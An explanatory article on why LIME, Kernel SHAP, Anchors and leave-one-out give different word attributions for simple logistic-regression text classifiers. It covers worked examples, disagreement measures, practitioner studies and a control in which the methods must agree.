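# Why local explanation methods disagree on simple text models, and how to find the cause

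## How LIME, SHAP and Anchors explain one prediction

Local explanation methods explain a single prediction of a trained machine-learning model. Most give each feature of the input a score, called an attribution, and some return a short rule instead. For a model that sorts restaurant reviews into positive and negative, the features are normally words. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, which uses game theory to calculate its scores. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) introduced a method that returns a few words whose presence almost guarantees the prediction. All three methods work without looking inside the model. They make altered copies of the input with some features removed, run the model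 on each copy and use the outputs to work out which features mattered.

LIME and Anchors were built for models too complex to read, but they can pick out different words even when the model is simple. *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (Lopardo and Garreau, 2022) tests them on a logistic regression, a model that adds up weighted word values and turns the sum into a probability. This one has a constant and only two nonzero weights, +5 for "good" and −1 for "love". For a review that the model classified as positive, LIME gave nonzero scores to both words, while Anchors returned only "good".

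These methods also disagree on data other than text. *XALIGN* (2026) compares LIME with two versions of SHAP in case studies that include German credit records, and the three do not always assign the same sign or size to a given range of a feature's values. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) points out that someone who sees only the explanations cannot tell a meaningful difference from an artefact. With a simple model, that person can also check the explanations against the coefficients, but this only works if they know what each tool computed.

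### From a review to a label

Most learning algorithms expect a list of numbers of fixed length, as scikit-learn's *Feature extraction* guide explains, and texts come in all lengths. The usual remedy is the bag of words: one position for each word in the vocabulary, holding the number of times the word occurs in the document. Word order is lost. TF-IDF refines the count so that a word counts for more if it is frequent in the document and rare elsewhere. In the version that Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, take from LIME's default setup, a word that occurs m times in the document and appears in n of the N documents of the corpus has

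idf = ln((N + 1) / (n + 1)) + 1

TF-IDF value = m · idf / √(sum of (m · idf)² over all words in the document)

In a corpus of 999 documents, a word that occurs in every document has an idf of 1. A word that occurs in 99 of them has an idf of ln(10) + 1, about 3.30, so a single occurrence of it counts more than three times as much. The division in the second line gives every document a vector of length one. It also makes each word's value depend on the other words in the document. If a document has two words with equal idf, each has the value 0.707, and deleting one raises the other to 1.

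A logistic regression multiplies each word's value by a coefficient, then sums the products and a constant to get the log-odds, L. It converts L into a probability, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−L)), and assigns the positive label when p is above one half, or equivalently when L is above zero. A tool might explain the log-odds, the probability or the label. The same change in L can change p by different amounts, depending on where L starts, and it changes the label only if L crosses zero.

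A very small case makes this concrete. Suppose the entire review is "Good, friendly, slow", and the model uses 1 for a word that is present and 0 for one that is absent, in place of TF-IDF, so that the arithmetic stays easy:

L = −1 + 3 good + 1 friendly − 1 slow

Three words can be present or absent in eight combinations, and the model's behaviour on all of them fits in a table.

| Words present | Log-odds | Probability of positive | Label |
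|---|---|---|---|
| none | −1 | 0.269 | negative |
| good | 2 | 0.881 | positive |
| friendly | 0 | 0.500 | negative (a tie) |
| slow | −2 | 0.119 | negative |
| good, friendly | 3 | 0.953 | positive |
| good, slow | 1 | 0.731 | positive |
| friendly, slow | −1 | 0.269 | negative |
| good, friendly, slow | 2 | 0.881 | positive |

The log-odds are additive in word presence, meaning that they equal a constant plus a fixed amount for each word present, but the probability is not additive. Adding "friendly" to an empty review raises the log-odds by 1 and the probability from 0.269 to 0.500. Adding it to a review that already contains "good" also raises the log-odds by 1, but the probability only rises from 0.881 to 0.953. The label doesn't change in either case.

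### LIME

*Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of LIME and its variants, divides the method into four stages: choosing the features, generating samples, fitting a model to the samples and presenting the result. For text, the default code implements these stages as follows.

1. List the distinct words of the document. Call their number d.
2. Draw a number k at random between 1 and d, each value being equally likely. Then draw k of the distinct words at random and delete every occurrence of them. The result is a perturbed sample. Record it as a row of ones and zeros, with a one for each word that survived.
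3. Run the model on the perturbed sample, including the TF-IDF step, and keep the output. For a classifier this is the probability of the class in question.
4. Repeat until there are 5,000 samples, and give each one a weight that falls as it departs from the original.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the outputs from the ones and zeros. Its coefficients are the attributions.

The fourth step uses the cosine distance between the sample's row and a row of all ones. As Mardaoui and Garreau point out, this distance depends only on how many words are missing, so the weight of a sample with k deletions is

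π = exp( −(1 − √(1 − k/d))² / (2ν²) )

The kernel width ν controls how quickly the weight falls. Its default is 0.25, but LIME's documentation gives it as 25 because the code multiplies the distance by 100. The 2016 paper has the same kernel without the 2, so widths from the paper and the code are not interchangeable. For the three-word review, the formula gives a weight of 0.764 with one word deleted, 0.240 with two and 0.0003 with all three. Since k is 1, 2 or 3 equally often, a third of the samples are empty reviews, which have almost no weight.

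The last step is a weighted ridge regression, which is ordinary least squares with a small penalty on large coefficients. Writing y for the model's output on a sample and z for its ones and zeros, LIME chooses the coefficients β that minimise

Σᵢ πᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ βⱼzᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ βⱼ²

where i runs over samples and j over words. The fitted line is the surrogate model, a readable stand-in for the real one near this document. The default λ is 1, which Mardaoui and Garreau treat as zero, reasonably enough, since thousands of samples swamp it when a document has a few dozen distinct words.

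By default, LIME shows the coefficients of only ten words. If the user asks for six or fewer, LIME picks them by adding one word at a time to the regression. For more than six, it keeps the words with the largest weights. A word that the model uses can therefore be missing from the display.

Mardaoui and Garreau worked out the scores LIME gives for some simple models that are already readable. If the model outputs 1 when a certain word is present and 0 otherwise, then with enough samples LIME gives that word a score of 1 and the others 0. If the output is a weighted sum of TF-IDF values, a word's score is about 1.36 times the product of its coefficient and its TF-IDF value. They derived the second result for a very wide kernel, assuming that no single word dominates the document, and found a close match in 100 runs at the default width. The factor is above 1 because the division in TF-IDF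 increases the values of the remaining words when LIME removes others. The result applies only to the weighted sum, since a probability is also affected by the curvature of the logistic function.

### Leave-one-out, the Shapley value and Kernel SHAP

It helps to come to SHAP by way of something simpler. Write f(S) for the model's output when only the words in the set S are present. The leave-one-out score of a word is the change in output when that word alone goes missing:

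f(all words) − f(all words except i)

This takes d + 1 runs of the model and involves no randomness. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) calls it "remove individual" and finds it in several older methods, including occlusion, which blanks out one part of the input at a time. It works poorly when words are redundant. Suppose a model returns 1 if a review contains "good" or "great", and the review contains both. Deleting either one doesn't change the output, so both words score zero even though the prediction depends entirely on them.

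The Shapley value deals with this by looking at more than one starting point. Imagine building the review up from nothing, one word at a time, and noting how much the output changes when word i arrives. The change depends on which words are already there, so average it over all possible orders. In the "good or great" case, "good" adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, and its Shapley value is one half. The general formula collects the orders by the set S of words that come before i. With c the number of words in S, it is

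φᵢ = Σ over S without i of [ c! (d − c − 1)! / d! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

In a three-word review, there are four such sets for each word. The empty set gets a weight of 1/3, each of the two one-word sets gets 1/6, and the set of both other words gets 1/3. The difference for the set of both other words is the leave-one-out difference, so leave-one-out gets a third of the weight in the Shapley value. The other two thirds go to differences measured with more words missing.

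Lundberg and Lee justify this average with a uniqueness result. They consider explanations that consist of a constant plus a score for each feature present, and they require three properties. The constant and the scores must add up to the model's output. A feature missing from the input must score zero. If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever else is present, its score must not drop. Only the Shapley values satisfy all three. The result holds for a fixed f(S), so someone must first choose which output f is and what it means for a word to be absent. Two correct Shapley calculations that make these choices differently will give different scores.

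With d words there are 2^d sets, over a billion for a text of thirty, so for most documents the full sum is out of reach. Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose method of estimation, gets around this with a regression of the same form as LIME's, on the same kind of ones and zeros. Only the weights differ, and there is no penalty term. A sample with c words present gets the weight

(d − 1) / [ C(d, c) · c · (d − c) ]

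where C(d, c) is the number of ways to choose c words out of d. With these weights, a regression over all the sets returns exactly the Shapley values. The formula divides by zero when no word or every word is present. Lundberg and Lee read this as an infinite weight, which forces the regression to pass exactly through those two outputs.

Kernel SHAP weights samples differently from LIME. For the three-word review, it gives all six partial reviews the same weight, 1/3, whereas LIME's weights fall from 0.764 with one word missing to 0.240 with two. For a ten-word review, Kernel SHAP gives a weight of 0.1 to each sample with one word left or one word missing, but only 0.0014 to a sample with five words left. Kernel SHAP must also match the model's output exactly on the empty review and the full review. LIME gives the empty review almost no weight, and its line need not pass through the prediction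 it is supposed to explain.

LIME and SHAP also differ in how they represent an absent word. Text LIME deletes the word. According to SHAP's documentation, Kernel SHAP replaces an absent feature with reference values from a background dataset that the user supplies. If the background is a single row of zeros, the reference is zero. If it is a sample of real reviews, Kernel SHAP combines the present features of the review being explained with the absent features' values from the background reviews, then averages the model's outputs.

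Lundberg and Lee's formula for linear models shows how much SHAP scores depend on the background. When the output is a weighted sum and the features are independent, the score of feature j is its coefficient × (its value − its average value in the background). With a row of zeros as the background, this is just coefficient × value. For a weighted sum of TF-IDF values, Kernel SHAP then gives coefficient × TF-IDF, and LIME gives about 1.36 times as much. Neither score is wrong. They differ because zeroing a column leaves the others unchanged, while deleting a word from the text rescales them. With real reviews as the background, a word missing from the review has a value of zero and an average above zero, so SHAP can give it a score, whereas text LIME scores only words that are in the document.

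Kernel SHAP's scores also depend on two software settings. It explains the output of the supplied function, usually a probability, unless the user chooses the "logit" link, which puts the scores in log-odds. Since version 0.47.0, it selects ten features by default, whereas earlier versions used an automatic rule.

### Anchors

Anchors gives no scores at all. It looks for a small set of words, A, such that the label almost always stays the same as long as those words stay in place, whatever happens to the rest. The measure of "almost always" is precision:

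precision(A) = probability that a perturbed sample gets the original label, given that it keeps all the words in A

Ribeiro and colleagues accept A as an anchor when its precision is at least 0.95. In their paper, they replace the other words with random words of the same part of speech, favoring similar words, so that the samples remain readable sentences. According to *A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023), the released code uses a simpler method by default. Each word outside A has a probability of one half of being replaced by the placeholder "UNK", independently of the others, and unlike in LIME, each occurrence of a word is treated separately. If the model uses TF-IDF and "UNK" is not in its vocabulary, this has the same effect as deleting the word.

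Suppose a model returns a positive label only if "very" and "good" are both present, and a review contains each word once. When no words are held fixed, both remain in a quarter of the samples, so the precision is 0.25. Holding "good" fixed raises the precision to 0.5, and holding both fixed raises it to 1, so the anchor is "very, good".

Several sets may pass the threshold. The whole document always does, with a precision of exactly 1, but it is useless as an explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore prefer the anchor with the largest coverage, which is the probability that the rule applies to a perturbed sample. The default code looks for the shortest anchor instead, since shorter rules tend to apply more often. That search is still too large to carry out in full, so the algorithm starts from the empty rule, adds one word at a time and keeps the ten most precise candidates at each round.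 It estimates their precision from samples and draws more samples where the ranking is still in doubt. The result approximates the shortest sufficient set, and when two sets of equal length both qualify, there may be no particular reason why the user sees one and not the other.

An anchor doesn't rank its words or give them signs, which partly explains the puzzle with "good" and "love". In a logistic regression on word presence, holding a word with a negative coefficient in place can only make a positive label less likely, so a shortest anchor for a positive prediction never includes such a word. LIME can show the same word with a negative score. An anchor also indicates only indirectly how close the prediction was to the model's decision boundary. Ribeiro and colleagues note that predictions near the boundary tend to need long anchors.

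### Where two methods can part

Covert and colleagues show that 26 explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, can each be defined by three choices: how to remove features, which model behaviour to explain and how to summarise each feature's influence. To trace a disagreement on text, it is more useful to divide these choices a little further, because the features, the choice of samples and the sample weights can each differ while everything else stays the same.

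| Choice | Text LIME | Kernel SHAP | Leave-one-out | Anchors for text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | probability of a class | what the supplied function returns, or its log-odds | any | class label |
| Reference | deletion | values from background data | any, often deletion or zero | "UNK" |
| Features | distinct words | columns of the input | any, here words | single occurrences of words |
| Samples | random number of deletions, then random words | sets of features present, all of them if feasible | one removal per feature | each word outside the candidate replaced with probability ½ |
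| Weights | fall with the number of deletions | equal for c and d − c words present, largest at the two ends | none | equal |
| Form of answer | regression coefficients | scores that add up to the change in output | one difference per feature | shortest set found with precision of at least 0.95 |

The entries describe defaults, which can differ between implementations of the same method. The ELI5 library's version of LIME uses the cosine similarity itself as the weight by default. On the three-word review, that would give a sample with two deletions a weight of 0.577, compared with 0.240 in the original code. The Interpreto library's version defaults to 100 perturbed samples instead of the original 5,000. It perturbs each word with probability one half and explains the model's logits, the raw scores before conversion into probabilities. Two people who report "the LIME explanation" of the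 same prediction may therefore have explained different outputs or used different samples and weights.

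## Measuring disagreement against a model whose answer is known

Two explanations of the same review can differ because they come from different methods, different runs of one method, or different models. Here, disagreement means only a difference between methods on the same prediction of the same model. A difference between runs is instability, and running each tool twice with different random seeds will reveal it. A difference between models is easier to miss, because a retrained classifier often returns the same label as the old one.

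It is hard to tell from a label how a model reached it. The model of the three-word review is L = −1 + 3 good + 1 friendly − 1 slow. Suppose a second model is L = −2 + 5 good − 1 friendly + 1 slow. Both label a version of the review positive exactly when it contains "good", so they agree on all eight combinations of words. But "friendly" counts in favour of a positive label in the first model and against it in the second, so correct explanations of the two models must differ.

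Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, measured how often trained models that predict the same class have different SHAP scores. The study fitted four tree-based models and a logistic regression to each of 24 datasets, kept the test cases on which all five predicted the same class, and compared the models' scores in pairs. The rank correlation between two models' scores, which is 1 when both put the features in the same order, was below 0.5 in 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons. It averaged 0.676 between two tree-based models and 0.415 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. On one text dataset, with 856 word features, more than 60% of comparisons fell below 0.5.

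Thackshanaramana attributes the gap to the type of model, based mainly on a test with identical training data. Attributions from two XGBoost models (ensembles of decision trees) with different seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000, while those from XGBoost and logistic regression had a correlation of 0.369. The 1.000 is weaker evidence than it looks because XGBoost with default settings doesn't subsample the data, so a new seed probably reproduced the same model. The study also used an exact algorithm, TreeSHAP, for the trees and Kernel SHAP for the logistic regression, so some of the gap may come from the change of procedure. Whatever causes the gap, the study still found that models can agree on a class and differ in their attributions. Lai, Cai and Tan had already reported something similar for text classification in *Many Faces of Feature Importance*. When a linear model and a neural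 network agreed on the label of a review, their most important words did not reliably overlap more than when they disagreed, and sometimes overlapped less.

Before tracing anything, it's worth checking that both tools call the same saved model with the same vocabulary and TF-IDF table. If they do, their log-odds for the unaltered review should match to several decimal places. Matching labels are not enough to confirm this.

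### Putting a number on disagreement

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) turned data scientists' descriptions of disagreement into six measures. Four use only the top k features of each explanation, which are the k features with the largest absolute attributions.

- Feature agreement is the number of features that appear in both top-k lists, divided by k.
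- Rank agreement counts only the shared features that hold the same position in both lists, again divided by k.
- Sign agreement counts only the shared features with the same sign.
- Signed rank agreement requires the same position and the same sign.
- Rank correlation compares the order of a chosen set of n features. It is Spearman's coefficient, 1 − 6 Σδ² / (n(n² − 1)) when there are no ties, where δ is the difference between a feature's two ranks.
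- Pairwise rank agreement is the share of all pairs of features that both explanations put in the same order.

Lai and colleagues instead use Jaccard similarity, the number of features the two lists share divided by the number of distinct features in the lists combined. For two lists of k features that share m, this is m / (2k − m). Jaccard similarity is lower than feature agreement whenever the lists overlap only partially. If they share half their features, for example, feature agreement is 0.5 and Jaccard similarity is 0.33. Figures from studies that use different measures are therefore not directly comparable.

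The measures can give very different results for the same pair of explanations. Suppose two methods explain the review "Fresh, friendly, cheap, slow, noisy" as follows.

| Word | Method A | Rank in A | Method B | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fresh | 0.40 | 1 | 0.31 | 2 |
| friendly | 0.30 | 2 | 0.38 | 1 |
| cheap | 0.20 | 3 | −0.12 | 3 |
| slow | −0.10 | 4 | −0.03 | 5 |
| noisy | −0.05 | 5 | −0.08 | 4 |

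| Measure | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Rank agreement | 0 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Sign agreement | 0 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Signed rank agreement | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At k = 3, the two methods select the same words, but their signed rank agreement is 0. Over all five words, the rank correlation is 1 − 6·4/120 = 0.8, and the pairwise rank agreement is also 0.8, since 8 of the 10 pairs are in the same order. Both figures are high even though the methods disagree about whether "cheap" had a positive or negative effect. The rank correlation here uses ranks that ignore signs. Ranking the same words from the most positive score to the most negative lowers it to 0.5.

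The choice of disagreement measure matters just as much with real data. By rank correlation, about a third of Thackshanaramana's pairs of models disagreed substantially, but 76.8% differed in at least one of their top three features and only 8.0% had no top-three feature in common.

Two random rankings of d features have an average feature agreement of k/d, so for the five-word review with k = 3, a score of 0.6 is no better than chance. Lai and colleagues draw a random baseline in their graphs for this reason. The baseline depends on text length, and agreement usually does too. In most of their comparisons, longer texts had less overlap.

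Rank correlation also works poorly on simple text models when most words have a coefficient of zero. If only "good" and "love" have nonzero weights and the review has thirty distinct words, the correct attribution for the other 28 is zero. LIME will give those words tiny scores in an arbitrary order, and a rank correlation over all thirty words will mostly measure that order. Calculating the correlation only over words with nonzero coefficients avoids this problem.

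When two explanations conflict, sign agreement on the top k words is usually the most informative place to start, with a small k fixed before looking at the results. A word that one method scores clearly positive and the other clearly negative is worth tracing. Rank swaps between words with almost equal scores are probably not worth tracing, particularly if rerunning one of the methods also swaps them.

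### What practitioners meet, and what they do about it

Krishna and colleagues began with half-hour interviews with 25 data scientists at three American companies who used local explanation methods in their work. Of these, 22 said they almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 (84%) said they had often run into disagreement. To judge whether explanations disagreed, 84% compared the sets of top features, 76% the features' signs and 72% their order. Twenty-four of the 25 thought that the raw scores of different methods could not be compared directly. Krishna and colleagues recruited the data scientists through groups and mailing lists for explainable machine learning, and the share of them who had often run into disagreement doesn't tell us what share of predictions has conflicting explanations.

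To measure that, they ran LIME, Kernel SHAP and four methods based on gradients, the slopes of the output with respect to each feature. The tabular datasets were COMPAS, with seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants, and German Credit, with twenty features for each of 1,000 loan applicants. They trained a logistic regression, a neural network with four hidden layers and two tree-based models on each dataset.

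Krishna and colleagues compared the two models in qualitative terms, reporting that disagreement was "similar or stronger" for the neural network across all measures and values of k. Replacing the network with an interpretable model therefore sometimes reduced disagreement and sometimes made little difference. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain the disagreement that remained, because they increased the number of samples for every sampling-based method until the scores settled. On COMPAS, they also ran Kernel SHAP on all 128 combinations of the seven features, which gives the exact Shapley values.

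Part of the disagreement comes from how the methods are defined. Krishna and colleagues found that the plain gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over nearby points. Gradient × Input agreed closely with Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input. Agreement between these two groups was poor, whatever the model. In a logistic regression, the gradient of the probability is the coefficient times a factor common to all features, so the plain gradient and SmoothGrad both rank features by coefficient. Gradient × Input ranks them by coefficient × value, and so does Integrated Gradients if its baseline is zero. Suppose a defendant is 40 years old with two prior convictions, and the coefficients are −0.05 for age and 0.3 for priors. Priors rank first by coefficient, but age ranks first by coefficient × value, and both rankings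 are correctly calculated from the same model (for age, −0.05 × 40 = −2.0; for priors, 0.3 × 2 = 0.6).

Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement may grow with the complexity of the model, because a complex model is harder to approximate. I would not lean on this, and their own results give mixed support — 

the highest agreement between LIME and Kernel SHAP came from the most complex model in the study, an image classifier called ResNet-18, with a feature agreement of 0.95 and a rank correlation of 0.90. On COMPAS, the logistic regression and the neural network had the same test accuracy, 0.84, so the network may have been close to linear there anyway.

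Their only text model was an LSTM, a neural network that reads words in order, trained to sort news by topic. With k = 11, a quarter of the average text, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Random rankings of an average-length text would score about 0.02. They conclude that disagreement may worsen as the number of features increases, and the methods did disagree more on German Credit than on COMPAS. The text comparison can't confirm this, because the model changed along with the number of features and there was no logistic regression on text.

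To study how people choose between conflicting explanations, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations of the COMPAS network. In 68% of the responses, participants said the two mostly or completely disagreed. When they saw disagreement, they chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the cases where it was an option, and Gradient × Input in 7.0% of the cases where it was. Their main reasons were the method's reputation or theory (33%), a match with their own intuition (32%), and a belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). None of these reasons involves checking the explanation against the model.

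Of the fourteen participants who said that they met disagreement in their daily work, half relied on personal rules, such as a favourite algorithm or good documentation, and 36% described no way of resolving it. Together these 12 people make up the 86% that the paper highlights. The other two proposed a measure of fidelity, meaning how well an explanation matches the model's behaviour. That is more promising, but there are many such measures, and *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, which compares them on tabular data, observes that having so many leaves users unclear on how to proceed.

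### Checking against the coefficients

A logistic regression allows a more direct check. Lopardo and Garreau take a word's contribution to be its coefficient multiplied by its TF-IDF value, which gives a true ranking of the words in each document. They then measure how well LIME and Anchors recover the top of that ranking. Anchors vary in length, so when Anchors returns N words, they compare those words and LIME's top N words, separately, with the top N in the true ranking. The score for each method is the Jaccard similarity, averaged over the test documents.

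| Reviews | LIME overlap | Anchors overlap | LIME time (s) | Anchors time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 0.96 ± 0.17 | 0.67 ± 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Yelp | 0.95 ± 0.22 | 0.29 ± 0.43 | 0.45 | 3.83 |
| IMDB | 0.94 ± 0.23 | 0.22 ± 0.35 | 0.73 | 33.87 |

This is good evidence that LIME with its default settings can find the most important words of a logistic regression, but the standard deviations show that the test is narrow. If every anchor had a single word, each document would score either 0 or 1, and an average of 0.29 would have a standard deviation of 0.45. The reported standard deviation is 0.43, and most of the others are similarly close to their single-word values. Many of the comparisons therefore probably tested only whether a method found the single top word, so they provide little evidence about the rest of LIME's ranking.

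The yardstick is not a fair test of whether Anchors is correct, because Anchors searches for a sufficient set of words, while the yardstick ranks words by their share of the credit. Take the review "Good, fresh" and a model with L = −2 + 4 good + 3 fresh. Either word alone is enough for a positive label, so both are perfect one-word anchors. The true ranking puts "good" first, so Anchors scores zero if it returns "fresh", even though "fresh" fully meets the definition of an anchor. Lopardo and Garreau acknowledge that an anchor need not match the most important words.

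The yardstick also favors LIME, because LIME's scores for a weighted sum of TF-IDF values follow nearly the same ranking, as Mardaoui and Garreau showed. Lopardo and Garreau explained only positive predictions, so a word with a large negative coefficient was unlikely to enter a shortest anchor, however important it was.

The low figures do show that a reader shouldn't treat an anchor as a list of the top words. To test whether an anchor is right, one would estimate its precision on new perturbed samples and check whether any shorter set of words also reaches 0.95. For the three-word review, the table of eight combinations is enough. The label is positive in all four combinations that contain "good", so the precision of "good" is 1. The precision of "friendly" and of "slow" is 0.5 each, so "good" is the only one-word anchor.

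### A control in which the scores must match

There is a case in which leave-one-out, the Shapley value and LIME's regression have to return the same numbers, and it makes a useful control. Suppose the output is additive in word presence. With zⱼ equal to 1 if word j is present and 0 if it is absent,

f(z) = a + b₁z₁ + b₂z₂ + … + b_d z_d

Removing word i from the full review lowers the output by bᵢ, so its leave-one-out score is bᵢ. Adding word i changes the output by bᵢ whichever words are already there, so its Shapley value, which is an average of these changes, is also bᵢ.

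LIME's regression minimises a weighted sum of squared errors, which can't be negative. If the constant is a and the coefficients are the b's, the fitted line passes through every sample, so all the errors are zero and the sum is at its minimum. This is true whatever the weights and whichever samples were drawn, so neither the kernel width nor the random draw makes a difference. Kernel SHAP also requires the line to pass through the empty and full reviews, but this line already does, so the requirement doesn't change the result.

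One condition is that the samples determine a unique linear model. With d words there are d + 1 unknowns, so the regression needs at least d + 1 distinct samples, but that many may not be enough. If two words always disappear together, the regression can determine only the sum of their coefficients. The full review plus the d versions that each omit one word are always enough. In general, the table of ones and zeros, with an added column of ones for the constant, must have rank d + 1, which any numerical library can check.

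The three-word review shows both the control and what happens without it, because its log-odds are additive but its probability is not. The LIME column for the probability contains no sampling noise because it gives the result for unlimited samples, with the default weights and no penalty.

| Word | Log-odds, all three methods | Probability, leave-one-out | Probability, Shapley value | Probability, LIME |
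|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 3 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| friendly | 1 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| slow | −1 | −0.07 | −0.14 | −0.17 |

When applied to the model's probability, leave-one-out and the Shapley value rank "friendly" second, while LIME ranks "slow" second. The model, the review and the set of possible deletions are the same throughout. Applying the methods to the log-odds instead removes the disagreement, even though they still weight the samples differently.

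With a TF-IDF model, deleting words from a review rescales the values of the remaining words, so the control needs a small wrapper function. The function calculates the TF-IDF vector of the original review once. For each perturbed sample, it sets the entries of the deleted words to zero, leaves the others unchanged, and returns the model's constant plus the sum of coefficient × value. Every method should then give each word its coefficient × TF-IDF value, the quantity Lopardo and Garreau use for their ranking.

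The tools also need matching settings. LIME should fit all the words with an ordinary unpenalised regression. Kernel SHAP should use a single row of zeros as its background, leave the output unconverted and skip feature selection. Running each tool with two seeds is a useful check, since the results should be identical apart from rounding.

If the numbers still differ, sampling and weights are not to blame, provided the samples meet the rank condition. The remaining suspects each leave a recognisable trace:

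- **Output:** one tool is explaining a probability, so its scores add up to less than 1 in absolute terms while the other's match the log-odds.
- **Reference:** SHAP gives scores to words that aren't in the review, because its background consists of real reviews.
- **Features:** one tool treats two occurrences of a word as separate features and splits its score between them.
- **Penalty:** LIME's scores are too small. With n equally weighted samples, each word present in about half of them, a ridge penalty of λ multiplies the coefficients by roughly n / (n + 4λ). For 100 samples and λ = 1, a coefficient of 3 comes back as about 2.88.

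Anchors can't reproduce the coefficients even here, because it returns a set of words rather than a score for each word. For the three-word review it returns "good", which is consistent with scores of 3, 1 and −1.

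## Checking that both methods answer the same question

Taking more samples brings a method's scores closer to the quantity it estimates. If two methods estimate different quantities, more samples won't make their scores agree. For example, with unlimited samples, LIME gives "good" a score of 3 when it explains the log-odds of the three-word review and 0.53 when it explains the probability, and changing the seed or kernel width won't make the two scores match.

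Sarpong and Commey (2026) state in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that when two methods make different choices of this kind, their disagreement "reflects the choices, not the model". They propose checking first that both methods explain the same number and divide the input into the same features, then what each method puts in place of an absent feature, and finally the approximation error, measured against a run with a larger budget. This order saves work because the early checks mostly involve reading settings. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applies the same rule in an experiment, requiring all methods compared on one model to explain the same function of the input, because otherwise a difference in scores could come from a difference in targets.

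### The output: log-odds, probability or label

For the full three-word review, the log-odds are L = −1 + 3 good + 1 friendly − 1 slow = 2, which gives a probability of 0.881 and a positive label. The label is 1 (positive) if the probability is above 0.5 and 0 (negative) otherwise. Leave-one-out needs one subtraction per word for each of these three outputs.

| Word removed | Log-odds left | Probability left | Label left | Score on log-odds | Score on probability | Score on label |
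|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | −1 | 0.269 | 0 | 3 | 0.61 | 1 |
| friendly | 1 | 0.731 | 1 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 |
| slow | 3 | 0.953 | 1 | −1 | −0.07 | 0 |

"Friendly" and "slow" have equal and opposite effects on the log-odds. "Friendly" affects the probability about twice as much as "slow" does, and neither word affects the label.

This happens because the logistic curve flattens towards its ends. Its slope is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at log-odds of 0, 0.105 at 2 and 0.045 at 3. Removing "friendly" lowers the review's log-odds from 2 to 1, where the curve is steeper, and changes the probability by 0.15. Removing "slow" raises the log-odds from 2 to 3, where the curve is flatter, and changes the probability by 0.07. On a confidently positive review, the probability scale therefore shrinks the scores of negative words more than those of positive words. The label is an extreme case because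 it changes only when the log-odds cross zero.

Explaining the probability instead of the log-odds can change which word ranks first by magnitude. For example, a review with log-odds of 2 might contain one word with a coefficient of 1 and another with a coefficient of −1.5. The negative word ranks first when leave-one-out is applied to the log-odds. On the probability, leave-one-out gives the positive word 0.15 and the negative word −0.09, so the positive word ranks first.

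However, switching the output between log-odds and probability cannot change the sign of a word's leave-one-out score or Shapley value if the log-odds are additive in word presence and the reference is deletion. The logistic curve always rises, so a word that raises the log-odds also raises the probability, whatever other words are present. If the output is the predicted label instead, the score either keeps its sign or becomes zero.

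If every sign is reversed, the tools are probably explaining opposite classes. The log-odds of a negative label are −L, where L is the log-odds of a positive label, so each word's score keeps its size but changes sign. The classes are easy to mix up. SHAP's *Sentiment Analysis with Logistic Regression* states that higher scores make a review more likely to be negative. Its next sentence states that the red features, which have positive scores, increase the chance of a positive review. The code labels the class "True" as positive, so the second statement is correct.

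SHAP scores for log-odds and probability can also have opposite signs when the background is a set of real reviews and the features are TF-IDF values. Suppose the log-odds are 10 times the TF-IDF value of "service", and this value is 0.2 in the review being explained and 0 and 0.5 in two background reviews. The log-odds are then 2 for the review and 0 and 5 for the background, so the score on the log-odds is 2 minus the background average of 2.5, or −0.5. The score on the probability is 0.881 − (0.5 + 0.993)/2 = +0.13. The background review with log-odds of 5 raises the average log-odds a lot but adds little to the average probability, because the probability curve is almost flat there.

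In *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, Kumar and Chandran (2021) measured how often such differences arise. They simulated a million inputs to a logistic regression with two independent, normally distributed features and calculated Shapley values for all three outputs. In the setting below, the two features' contributions to the log-odds have standard deviations of 2 and 1.

| Outputs compared | Sign differs, average log-odds 0 | Sign differs, average log-odds 1 | Top feature differs, average log-odds 0 | Top feature differs, average log-odds 1 |
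|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds and probability | 6.45% | 10.71% | 3.53% | 5.53% |
| Probability and label | 17.51% | 16.81% | 3.42% | 5.24% |
| Log-odds and label | 21.63% | 23.94% | 6.95% | 10.77% |

When Kumar and Chandran made both standard deviations a hundred times smaller, log-odds and probability almost never disagreed, because the curve is nearly straight over a short range. With standard deviations a hundred times larger, probability and label almost never disagreed, because the curve then looks like a step. The spread matters for text too, but the percentages don't carry over, because a feature that records only whether a word is present can't produce the sign changes, since no background value lies beyond the value being explained. If removing words moves the log-odds by a tenth or two, the probability scores are close to p(1 − p) times the log-odds scores and the ranking hardly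 changes, but if it moves them by 3, as removing "good" does, the choice of output matters.

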